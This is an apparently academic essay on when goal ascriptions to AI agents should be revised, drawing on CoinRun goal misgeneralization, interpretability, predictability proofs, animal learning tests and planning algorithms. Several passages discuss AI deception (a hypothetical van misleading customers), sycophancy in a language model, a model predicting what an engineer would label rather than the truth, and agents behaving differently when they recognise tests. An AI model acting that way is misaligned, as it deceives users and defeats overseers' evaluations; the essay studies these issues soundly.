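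*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a well-known case of replacement in AI. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The agent learned to get past the obstacles and reach it, and anyone watching would have said it was after the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it often ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

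It would have been an overreaction to stop describing the agent as having goals, since it was still good at reaching a destination. "It seeks the coin when the coin is at the end" is accurate but doesn't cover other levels. "It seeks the end of the level" fits the agent's behaviour both before and after the change. That description may also need revising, because the agent might simply have been heading right. Testing it on a level that ends on the left could help distinguish the two explanations.

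CoinRun also shows that a goal ascription can depend on what "reliably" means. On the record reading, there was no fact during training about whether the agent sought the coin or the end of the level, because the two were always in the same place. The counterfactual reading implies that there was such a fact, since the trained agent would already have run past a coin placed elsewhere. The goal ascription had to be revised because researchers moved the coin and watched what the agent did. The result is good evidence for the first premise, but it leaves open whether examining the network before the coin moved could have led to the same conclusion.

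### Which concepts depend on the mechanism

Whether a discovery about the mechanism should lead us to withdraw a goal ascription also depends on the concept in question. Shevlin distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system does something, from "shallow" ones, which mostly do not. Mental imagery is a deep concept. People with aphantasia report having little or no mental imagery, but they perform accurately on tasks that normally involve it, such as mentally rotating an object. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have a different kind of it. Belief and desire are shallower, because people ascribe them largely on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour.

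Shevlin compares psychological concepts to the verbs "swim" and "fly". Aeroplanes fly although they don't move like birds, but we hesitate to say that submarines swim. He concedes that this fact about English matters little to fluid mechanics, and that the distinction between deep and shallow psychological concepts may likewise reveal little about what AI systems can do. But the distinction does affect when people are right to use the concepts.

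"The van plans a route to the customer" seems to combine a fairly shallow concept, having the goal of reaching the customer, with a deeper one, planning. Planning is deeper because someone who gets home by following signposts hasn't planned a route, however reliably they arrive. If the developers find that the van uses a heuristic, they might withdraw the claim about planning but keep the claim about the goal, at least for conditions in which the heuristic usually succeeds.

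Other philosophers think that even belief and desire are deep. As Shevlin explains, Jerry Fodor held that having a belief or desire means standing in a certain relation to a structured internal representation that helps cause behaviour. On this view, a system could behave just like a believer without having any beliefs. Some accounts also require features of human psychology, such as discomfort when evidence contradicts a belief, and language models would probably not meet these requirements.

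Shevlin suggests that part of this disagreement is about what a theory should cover. Vertebrates detect light with one type of receptor cell, while insects and molluscs can use another. A theory of vertebrate vision should mention the vertebrate type, but a theory of vision in all animals has to be more abstract. Similarly, a theory of goals that covers both humans and neural networks may have to leave out much of what is distinctive about human desire. It is an open question whether such a theory would still identify anything scientifically useful.

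### Relating "it deceives" to what the network computes

Suppose the van keeps telling customers that it is two minutes away when it is ten minutes away, and its developers wonder whether it is deceiving people. "It deceives" is an intentional description, but interpretability methods produce algorithmic ones, such as "these activations encode the distance, and those raise the score of a certain message." There is no general method for translating one kind of description into the other.

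Deception might consist of several parts rather than a single internal variable that developers could read off. These parts might include an estimate of the true arrival time, a prediction of what the customer will believe, and a tendency to choose messages that produce that belief. The network might also have separate mechanisms for misleading different customers, or nothing that specifically represents the policy. For example, a chess program can reliably protect its king although no line of its code is written for that purpose, because the habit results from searching through thousands of sequences of moves.

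Even when an internal pattern closely matches behaviour, its meaning can be unclear. Chalmers discusses a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. The feature might represent a goal of flattering the user, or it might reflect only a behavioural disposition, since a model can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. Goals are also hard to probe for. Researchers can train a probe to read a board position because they know where the pieces are, but they rarely have independent information about a network's goals.

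There may not be one correct way to divide a network into parts. Some methods find more or fewer features depending on the experimenters' choices, which many researchers regard as a problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that one division must be correct. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. The paper suggests judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, an account of the van's network could be good enough for a forecast even if it has no component labelled "deception".

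The counterfactual reading connects the two kinds of description more practically. If the van is deceiving customers to stop them cancelling, its messages should depend on how it expects them to react, and should become more honest if customers no longer cancel late orders. If its arrival estimates are merely optimistic, the messages should stay the same. The developers can look for activations that encode the expected reaction, then ablate them and see whether the messages change. The result could change their forecast even if they never find a state they would call deceiving.

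This works only if the developers can say what deception would lead the van to do, and there is no settled account of deception. Williams and colleagues say that philosophical work is needed on what deception and lying are, and on whether AI models have the cognitive states they require. Shevlin thinks that labels such as "deceit" should describe stable patterns of behaviour across contexts rather than isolated remarks. That requirement is sensible, but it does not specify which contexts matter.

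The developers could also drop intentional descriptions and predict behaviour from the algorithm alone. Chalmers accepts that algorithmic explanations often predict better, but argues that they can be very hard for people to understand, don't explain why a system acted as it did, and may miss generalisations. The description "It misleads customers who are about to cancel" is less precise than an account of the circuits involved, but it gives the developers a better idea of what else to check.

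### Which revisions each position allows

On the record reading of interpretationism, internal evidence cannot justify any of the three revisions. The developers could narrow or replace the ascription after the van stopped at a barrier, because that would change the record, but no finding about the network could justify doing so earlier.

The counterfactual reading allows the developers to withdraw, narrow or replace a goal ascription in response to a finding that changes the forecast of the van's behavior. They might withdraw "it plans routes" if they found a table of stored routes, or narrow it if they found a position signal that fades on long trips. They might replace the goal if the network turned out to track the delivery record rather than the parcel. The van's later behavior could still overturn any of these revisions.

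Block's psychologism also allows us to withdraw an ascription when the forecast stays the same. But his argument is about intelligence, and extending it to goals would require arguing that the same kinds of processing rule out having a goal. That could be difficult, since Chalmers thinks even a thermostat plausibly has goals in an undemanding sense. Psychologism alone gives no reason to narrow or replace an ascription, because learning that a machine looks up its replies doesn't reveal what other goal it might have. Block could still accept either revision if the forecast changed.

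If Fodor is right, all three revisions are possible without changing the forecast of what the van will do. The developers could find that the representation controlling the van is about the delivery record rather than the parcel. They would then have reason to replace the goal they had ascribed, even if the new one predicted the same behaviour in every situation.

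## What tested behaviour leaves open

Most of these revisions depend on a finding that changes the forecast of what the van will do. A finding can do that only if the tests did not already settle the forecast, and the two taxi networks trained on Manhattan showed that tests can leave it open. More surprisingly, Bellot and colleagues proved that two agents can behave alike in training and differently afterwards even if both plan perfectly towards the same known goal.

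### A perfect planner with a known goal

One paper describes an agent that should be easy to predict. It has a world model and always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility is a score between 0 and 1. Its observers know what the score measures and have watched the agent long enough to know how often each decision led to each result. They cannot see the world model, but they assume it is *grounded*, meaning that it gives the correct probability for every result of every decision in the training environment.

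Then the environment changes in a way that the agent knows about. Many world models may fit everything the observers have seen, so the observers can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better in all of those models. The agent is *weakly predictable* if they can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is sometimes enough. The van's developers might be content to know that it won't drive through the barrier, even if they can't tell which bridge it will take instead.

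In the paper's main example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. The patients are of five equally common types, which the observers can't tell apart. Someone wants to use the agent for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows two world models the agent might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome of treatment 0, then treatment 1.

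| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | Outcomes on the drug, model A | Outcomes on the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models give the same predictions for everything that happened in training, where treatment 1 was the better choice. Their predictions also match for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. They differ for the other three types, which nobody has seen with a blood pressure of 1. In model A, the expected utilities on the drug are 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so the agent keeps prescribing treatment 1. In model B, they are 0.8 and 0.4, so it switches to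 treatment 0. More training data of the same kind would not distinguish the models, because both already predict it perfectly.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when a change fixes some variable at a known value. Roughly, another decision's worst case must beat its best case. In the worst case, treatment 1 fails for everyone whose blood pressure used to be 0, and its expected utility is 0.4. In the best case, treatment 0 works for all of those patients, and its expected utility is 0.8. Since 0.4 is less than 0.8, the observers can't rule out treatment 0. They can't rule out treatment 1 either, because its best case is 1 and treatment 0's worst case is only 0.2. The agent is therefore not even weakly predictable. Whenever the condition fails, two world models exist that fit all the observations but rank the decisions differently.

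The observations narrow the possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. They would narrow it further if the new condition had been common in training. Suppose 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 had worked for all of them and treatment 0 for a third of them. Then treatment 1 would have a worst case of 0.9 and treatment 0 a best case of 0.4, so the observers could rule out treatment 0.

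The same problem could arise with the van. Suppose its developers are certain that it plans perfectly and wants only to deliver the parcel quickly. Its world model might predict either that the next bridge stays clear when the usual one closes or that it jams at once. Both models are consistent with a thousand drives over the usual bridge while it is open. After the closure, a van with the first model would take the next bridge, while a van with the second would queue for the ferry. So even if internal evidence established that the van was a planner, the developers would still have reason to find out what its world model contained.

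### What the assumptions exclude

These assumptions make the agent easier to predict than most real ones. They exclude any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, such as one that follows a heuristic and has no world model, and any agent that fails to notice the change, as a van might fail to notice a barrier. The observers also need data on every decision, so the agent must have tried both treatments at least occasionally in training. A van that crossed the same bridge on every drive would not have provided this data.

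Bellot and colleagues examine what happens when some of the assumptions are only roughly true. In their illustration, the possible advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If the world model's probabilities can be slightly wrong, that range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. The kind of change matters too, because if the agent learns that something about blood pressure will work differently but not what, the observers can't rule out any decision, however much training data they have.

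The assumption that the observers know the agent's utility may be the hardest to satisfy. The CoinRun agent, for instance, had learned a goal that matched its training objective only in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that, even if all its training labels are correct, could learn to predict either the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. These two policies give different labels on adversarial code. Bellot and colleagues find that the observers can still derive bounds if they know how closely the agent's standard of success tracks the one they measure, but not if the two could be unrelated.

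This difficulty is milder with animals. Someone who knows that a dog wants food can work out from its actions where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that observers are often unsure of both an AI agent's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two may fit the same actions.

Tested behaviour leaves some claims about an agent open even when the environment hasn't changed. Suppose someone says the medical agent intends to be fair, meaning that it would expect the same outcome for a patient if that patient had belonged to a different group. Whether this is true depends on what the agent's world model implies about a hypothetical patient. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can never show that such an agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair by this standard.

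### A thousand tests without a failure

If the drives were independent, the van's clean record justifies 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A van that failed on a proportion p of drives would pass all thousand with probability (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003.

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. They call it the rule of three, because the upper limit after n cases is roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine trial results, warns that a treatment may still be harmful even if no adverse events were seen. It advises asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for them. The van's developers should likewise ask whether their tests recorded near misses as well as late parcels.

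The limit applies only to situations drawn from the same range as the tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 50 of the thousand drives were at night, the limit for night driving is 3/50, or 6%. None of the thousand drives involved a closed bridge, so the tests set no limit on the failure rate at closed bridges.

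A low overall failure rate can hide a situation in which the van always fails. If the bridge is closed on one drive in a thousand and the van stops at the barrier every time, its overall failure rate is only 0.1%. A test of a thousand randomly chosen drives has a 37% chance of including no closures, in which case the van would pass.

### Testing what the agent wants and knows

The developers could learn more from behaviour by finding a situation in which a planner and a heuristic agent would act differently, then putting the van in it. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds get tighter if the observers have watched the agent in several environments and its world model is accurate in all of them. Psychologists have also used behaviour to tell mechanisms apart for decades.

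A rat that has learned to find food in a maze raises much the same question as the van. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of this research, lists three explanations that the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues considered, all of which fit a successful run. The rat might have learned to run along paths with certain features, such as a pattern of knotholes. It might instead have learned to turn right at the junction, or to head for the place where the food is.

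*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an animal acts because it expects and wants a particular result. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard version. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and make it ill after it eats the pellets, so that it no longer wants them. When they return the lever, pressing it produces nothing, because a rat that received pellets during the test could learn then that pressing now had an unpleasant result. If the rat presses less, it must have learned earlier that the lever produces pellets, and its pressing must depend on whether it wants them. Psychologists call this goal-directed action, and they call the behaviour a habit if the rat presses as much as before.

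The test can separate animals that looked alike in training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. All the mice learned to press at a similar rate, then one group had two days on the final training schedule and the other had seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had been working for. Before another, it could drink the other flavour instead, to control for being full. The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on their own flavour, while the longer-trained mice pressed about as much in both tests.

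The researchers then delivered the drink automatically every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the wait. The longer-trained mice pressed more than the others, so they got fewer drinks. When the researchers inhibited a brain region associated with habits, the longer-trained mice became sensitive to both changes. In this case, the behavioural tests and the internal intervention supported the same distinction.

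The van's developers could run a similar test by cancelling an order halfway through a drive. If the van received the cancellation but still continued to the customer's door, it would be behaving rather like an overtrained mouse.

Different mechanisms may produce the same result on a single test. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, a study of lever pressing in rats, found that devaluing the reward made no difference to pressing after two or eight training sessions, reduced it after 16, and again made no difference after 31. Rats at the beginning and end of training therefore gave the same result, and the researchers had to add an unfamiliar lever in a further test to tell them apart. Rats reliably distinguished the familiar lever from the new one after long training, but not early on.

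### Blocking the route

*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) describes another kind of test, closer to the van's situation. Rats learned where the goal was in a square maze made of 100 removable sections. The researchers then took out sections to block the direct route, and later changed the layout 24 more times. People did the same task in virtual reality, and three kinds of artificial agent did it in simulation.

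The researchers had written the agents' algorithms, so they knew how each worked. A *model-free* agent learned which move from each position had brought reward, but not where the moves led. When its route was blocked, it tended to stay in the same area, and it often failed if the new route first led away from the goal. A *model-based* agent searched through possible routes on an internal map. It did best overall, though it made some poor choices while its map was out of date. The third agent used a *successor representation*, a learned prediction of which positions tend to follow from the current one. At first it made mistakes like the model-free agent's, but it adapted faster. All three had started with the best possible estimates for the open maze, so the blocked routes revealed differences that the open maze did not.

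The rats and people were harder to classify. The successor representation was the best match on 60% of the rats' trials and 70% of the people's, and another agent matched better on the rest. The comparison also covered only three agents. It can show which of these the rats and people most resemble, but they might be using a method that none of the three uses.

Even passing a blocked-route test can be hard to interpret. In 1946, Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 36% took the one that led almost straight to where the food had been. Tolman concluded that the rats had a map of their surroundings. But a lamp had stood behind the food, and a rat could have found the right path by heading for the light. Wilson and Wilson repeated the experiment with people in a virtual maze that had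 no distinctive cue near the goal, and the participants did not pick the direct path (*Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, 2018).

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including Tolman's original. Animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they favoured paths next to the one they had trained on. The lamp may not explain Tolman's result, since the review found that it rarely guided choices in later experiments. Either way, Tolman's one striking success was weak evidence of a map.

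For the van, the developers should choose a closure that a heuristic agent would be unlikely to get round by luck. *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, a paper on how brains handle obstructed paths, notes that an animal that can see the goal along another path only needs to approach it. Other detours require the animal to move away from the goal first. A test where the van must first drive away from the customer would therefore be more informative than one where another bridge lies straight ahead.

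### Recovering a world model from behaviour

In principle, behaviour can reveal even more than this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, one can work out an approximate world model from an agent's policy, which specifies the action the agent would take after any history and for any goal.

The method gives the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose the van makes ten attempts to cross a bridge with unreliable traffic lights, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. For different values of r, the developers ask it to choose between succeeding more than r times and succeeding at most r times. A perfect agent tries for more than r successes as long as r is 8 or less. It switches when r reaches 9, because nine or fewer successes are more likely than ten. The developers can infer from this switching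 point that the probability of crossing is roughly 0.9. They could recover a model of the whole environment by repeating this for every action in every state.

The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can see the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must also be competent at goals with up to n steps. Its chance of achieving each one must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If an action leads to some result with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

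√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. If the agent can handle goals with 501 steps, the bound falls to about 0.03. The bound is much less useful for rare events. With P = 0.01 and 51 steps, it is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could be competent without having learned about such events at all.

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. In a small simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to some cases where they can't see the full state. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the probabilities, in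 which case they can't be recovered from it. Richens and colleagues also prove that observers can learn nothing about these probabilities from the policy of an agent optimised only for the immediate results of its actions.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the medical example, because Richens and colleagues assume knowledge of what an agent would do with a wide range of goals. The medical agent's observers have seen a thousand deliveries, all with one goal in one environment, which show only a small part of the agent's complete policy across such a range.

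An agent that can pursue new goals may still not cope with new environments. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can pursue any goal in its usual environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose the warning lights at the bridge always come on just as the barrier closes. The van can plan well without knowing whether the lights control the barrier or the barrier controls the lights, but the difference matters if an engineer disconnects them. The developers could therefore recover an accurate model of the city in its usual state and still not know what the van would do after such a change.

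The theorem also does not show how the agent chooses its actions. The policy contains the recovered model in principle, but Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. They add that looking inside an agent may reveal knowledge that their method misses, for instance if the agent understands its environment but plans badly.

### Where tests run out

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which behavioural experiments could identify an agent's goal. The observer must be able to see everything and design any environment, and the agent must maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments. But designing any environment is often impossible, and assuming perfect generalisation means assuming much of what the van's developers want to find out.

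Some situations are too dangerous or expensive to stage. The developers can close a street on a test track, but they can't flood the city to see what the van does during an evacuation. They can simulate a flood, but they would need some reason to think the van will treat a real one the same way. Animal experiments suggest caution. Bouton reports that rats' habitual lever-pressing weakens in a different box, and that a change of context can restore goal-directed behaviour. A test may therefore correctly identify what controls an animal's behaviour in one place but not what will control it elsewhere.

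Other situations are too rare or too numerous to cover with tests. By the rule of three, showing that the van fails less than once in a million drives would take about three million drives without a failure. Choosing the hardest cases reduces the number of tests, but only if the developers know which cases are hard. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of road closures. They may also have overlooked the explanation that matters, and would then have no reason to test for it.

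Finally, developers learn little from tests that an agent can recognise, since it may behave differently the rest of the time.

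## How heuristics and lookahead come apart in new situations

In the worked example, the van's developers estimated a 0.95 chance that a planner would take the detour at a closed bridge and a 0.10 chance that a heuristic agent would. They assumed that the van was one or the other. Many agents fall in between, and for these the forecast can depend on details such as how many steps ahead the agent looks.

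### What counts as lookahead

A heuristic maps features of the current situation to an action without representing the action's later consequences. For example, an agent might take the road that points most directly at the customer without working out where that road leads. Heuristics can be complicated, and some work very well.

Lookahead means representing future states or actions and letting their value affect the present choice of action. A network that encodes a later junction isn't using lookahead if its turns don't depend on that encoding. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning more narrowly, as mentally simulating possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Under their definition, an agent that looks ahead but settles for a decent option isn't planning.

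Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, has a standard way to calculate the value of an action. If every action has one certain result, it can be written like this:

Q(s, a) = γ × [r(s′) + V(s′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The action leads to state s′, r(s′) is the reward for arriving there, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available from there. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A full planner finds V(s′) by applying the formula again to every action available in s′, and continues until every path ends.

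This is rarely practical because of combinatorial explosion. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves on average, so there are roughly 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, ways to play the next six. Agents have to cut the calculation short, and the various ways of doing so produce the mixed cases. One of these is *heuristic search*, which is a form of lookahead despite its name. The agent uses rough estimates of how good different states are, so that it needs to explore only some of the sequences.

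### Two paths and three agents

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a prize of 10 on the third step, and the right path leads to a prize of 6 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the left path is worth 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 10 = 7.29 and the right path is worth 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 6 = 4.86.

Three agents face this choice. One follows the rule "go left", one is a full planner, and one is a two-step planner, which looks two steps ahead and uses a stored estimate, or *cached value*, for everything beyond that. Two steps along the left path, the prize is one step away, so the two-step planner has learned that this spot is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. It therefore values the left path at 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 9 = 7.29, just as the full planner does. All three agents go left every time they take the test.

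If the left prize is cut to 5 and both planners know about it, going left is worth only 3.65, so the full planner switches to the right. An agent following the rule still goes left. The two-step planner also goes left, because the left prize lies beyond its limit and the cached value it uses is still 9.

In the next case, the prize is back at 10 and a barrier blocks the second step of the left path. The full planner goes right, and the rule-follower walks up to the barrier. This time the two-step planner also goes right, because the barrier is within its two-step limit. If the barrier had been on the third step, the two-step planner would have gone left.

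So the two-step planner acts like the rule-follower after one change and like the full planner after another. To forecast what it will do, someone would need to know how far ahead it looks and what it relies on beyond that point, not just that it looks ahead.

Cached values can even make a planner do worse than a rule. Suppose the left prize is 5 again, the agents can turn round, and the two-step planner has reached the spot next to the prize. Taking the prize is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But the cached value of that spot is still 9, so stepping away and coming back seems to be worth 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 9 = 7.29. The planner steps away, and unless it updates its cached values, it will never take either prize, while the rule-follower collects the 5.

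### Between a rule and a full plan

An agent can also cache the value of each action and do no lookahead. At the fork, it would store 7.29 for left and 4.86 for right. Model-free learning, which one of the agents in the simulated rat maze used, usually produces cached values like these. Using them is close to using a heuristic, because each number summarises past consequences without representing what they were.

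After the left prize falls to 5, this agent keeps going left until its stored value for left drops below its stored value for right. If each trip moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the prize the agent received, this takes 11 trips. If the developers fixed the agent's weights before release, it never switches.

The successor representation, which resembled the rats' navigation better than two rival methods did, separates where a path leads from what the agent finds there. *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several types of reward, explains that the agent stores how much it can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted, and multiplies these expected visits by the rewards. For the fork, it would store 0.729 for the left prize and 0.81 for the right one. When the left prize drops to 5, the agent immediately values it at 0.729 × 5 = 3.65 and goes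 right. If a barrier appears instead, the stored 0.729 is out of date, and the agent goes left. The two-step planner did the opposite in both cases.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tested people on both kinds of change. Participants learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they chose between the two opening stimuli, which they hadn't seen since the change. Someone with a simple successor representation should choose correctly after the rewards are swapped but not after the third stimuli are, although researchers have traditionally taken success on either version as a sign of model-based learning.

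The two-step planner at the fork has real counterparts. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of human planning called plan-until-habit, in which people search forward to some depth and then use values from habit beyond that. The model reproduces the effect of time pressure on how deeply people plan, so the same person might plan more deeply on one day than on another. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and video games, also searches ahead with a learned model and uses a learned value where the search stops. Another learned component, its *policy prior*, suggests which actions to explore. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), limiting the depth of this search produces behaviour between that of the policy prior and a full search.

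An agent may also have learned to copy a planner's output. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, searches ahead to choose its moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to score about 15 billion moves from 10 million games, then trained a transformer to predict the scores. The network scores each legal move and picks the best, without any explicit search. In fast online games it had a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

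The copy still had odd weaknesses. Its only input is the current board, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition. When several moves seemed certain to win, it sometimes switched between ways of winning and could fail to win. The lack of explicit search also doesn't rule out lookahead inside the network, since researchers have found evidence of learned planning in a network whose training method involved no planning.

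In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to copy Stockfish's best move and then had it play variants of chess. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. Yet at least 95% of its moves were legal in every variant, so its ability to make legal moves carried over better than its ability to win.

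The size of its decline depended on its opponent. Against opponents on the chess site Lichess, it had about the same rating in Chess960 as in standard chess. The researchers suggest that the opponent matters because Stockfish searches both games in the same way, while humans also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings.

Finally, some agents use lookahead only in some states. The review of human planning describes how people might choose between habit and planning, for example by relying on whichever is less uncertain. Chess players, especially stronger ones, think longer in positions where planning helps more. Forecasting the behavior of an agent like this requires knowing what triggers its planning. Suppose it goes left by habit unless something at the fork looks unfamiliar. A visible barrier would make it stop and plan, but a smaller prize out of sight would not.

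### Which changes affect which mechanism

The table extends the example to four kinds of change. Its entries apply to an agent that has information about the change, from its observations or its world model, but has not been retrained.

| Mechanism | New appearance | Changed rewards | Changed consequences of actions | Longer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Acts as before unless the rule uses a feature that changed | Acts as before | Acts as before, even if the action now leads nowhere | Copes if the rule still works at each step |
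| Cached action values | May not recognise the state, and so use the wrong value | Acts as before | Acts as before | May have no good values for distant states |
| Successor representation | May not recognise the state | Switches | Acts as before | May have no good predictions for distant states |
| Short lookahead with cached values at its limit | May plan from the wrong state | Switches if the change is within its limit | Switches if the change is within its limit | Relies more on cached values |
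| Imitation of a planner | May misread the situation | Tends to choose what the planner would have chosen before | Acts plausibly at first, but worse the further the situation is from training | May stall or drift between stages |
| Lookahead in some states only | Plans if the change triggers planning | Acts as before unless something triggers planning | Acts as before unless something triggers planning | Depends on which stages trigger planning |
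| Full lookahead | Copes if it recognises the state | Switches | Switches | Copes, but errors in its world model add up |

These predictions are about idealised agents. Even a change of appearance can be hard for an agent with a world model. *Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of world models in changing environments, found that spatial shifts caused the largest failures when a network's representation used absolute positions, though the shifted scene might look much the same to a person.

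A robot experiment supports several of the other cells. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares a planning system with policies trained to imitate demonstrations. The planner proposes an action, uses a world model to generate video of what would happen, and revises the action if the video shows a problem. When the researchers moved the objects to new places, a leading imitation policy succeeded in 1.7% of trials and the planner in 82.0%. The imitation policies often grasped at the empty space where an object used to be. On longer tasks made by joining two familiar ones, the figures were 9.6% and 72.0%. The imitation policies often finished the first part and then hardly moved, because no demonstration had shown them how to get from one part to the next.

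The two systems differ in more than lookahead, because the planner also includes a general-purpose vision-language model. A fairer comparison is with a version that used the same vision-language model and reasoned about what to do, but did not check its actions in the world model. That version succeeded in 37.7% of trials with new layouts and 42.0% of the longer tasks. Checking actions in the world model therefore roughly doubled the success rate on new layouts, though much of the planner's advantage over imitation came from other differences.

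Zhang and colleagues also prove a result about when planning should beat imitation across a set of tasks with different rewards, where actions have the same consequences in every task. A planner can use everything it learns about those consequences on all the tasks, whereas a demonstration shows the right action for only one. With K training episodes in total, the planner's shortfall from the best possible score on each task shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there is a set of tasks on which its average shortfall is at least proportional to the number of tasks divided by K, up to a ceiling.

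The planner has an advantage only when there are enough tasks and it can tell what counts as success on a new one. If it has to learn the rewards for each task separately, it incurs the same penalty as the imitator. The theorem assumes that actions keep the same consequences, so it supports the table's predictions about changed rewards but not those about a closed bridge.

### When lookahead goes wrong

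An agent with lookahead can still generalise poorly, because its choice depends on its world model and on its evaluation of the states it predicts, and either can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, analysing their own system, give a bound on how far the chosen action may fall short of the best one. Errors in the world model and the evaluation add directly to this bound, and considering more candidate actions does not reduce that part of it.

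*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a trained world model supports planning. MuZero's model predicted rewards almost perfectly over very short periods, but its errors grew as it looked further ahead and were larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to take. The researchers then removed the policy prior, so that the search no longer favoured MuZero's usual actions, and estimated values from the world model alone. This search failed completely in two of three games. In the third it worked partly, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model.

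MuZero's model is least reliable for unfamiliar sequences of actions. This is a problem for forecasts about new situations, which often call for unusual actions. If MuZero's usual route stopped working, for example, it would have to consider these unfamiliar sequences. The weakness is normally hard to see because the policy prior steers the search towards familiar actions. He and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to agents that learn their models differently.

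Learned planners have also struggled with something close to the two-path example. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained agents in environments with two prizes, worth 4 and 2. They then cut the larger prize to 1 and let the agents train only in a small area around it, which the agents couldn't leave until the episode ended. An agent with a good world model should be able to work out that the other prize is now the better target from nearly anywhere outside that area. Two planning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, failed to do so.

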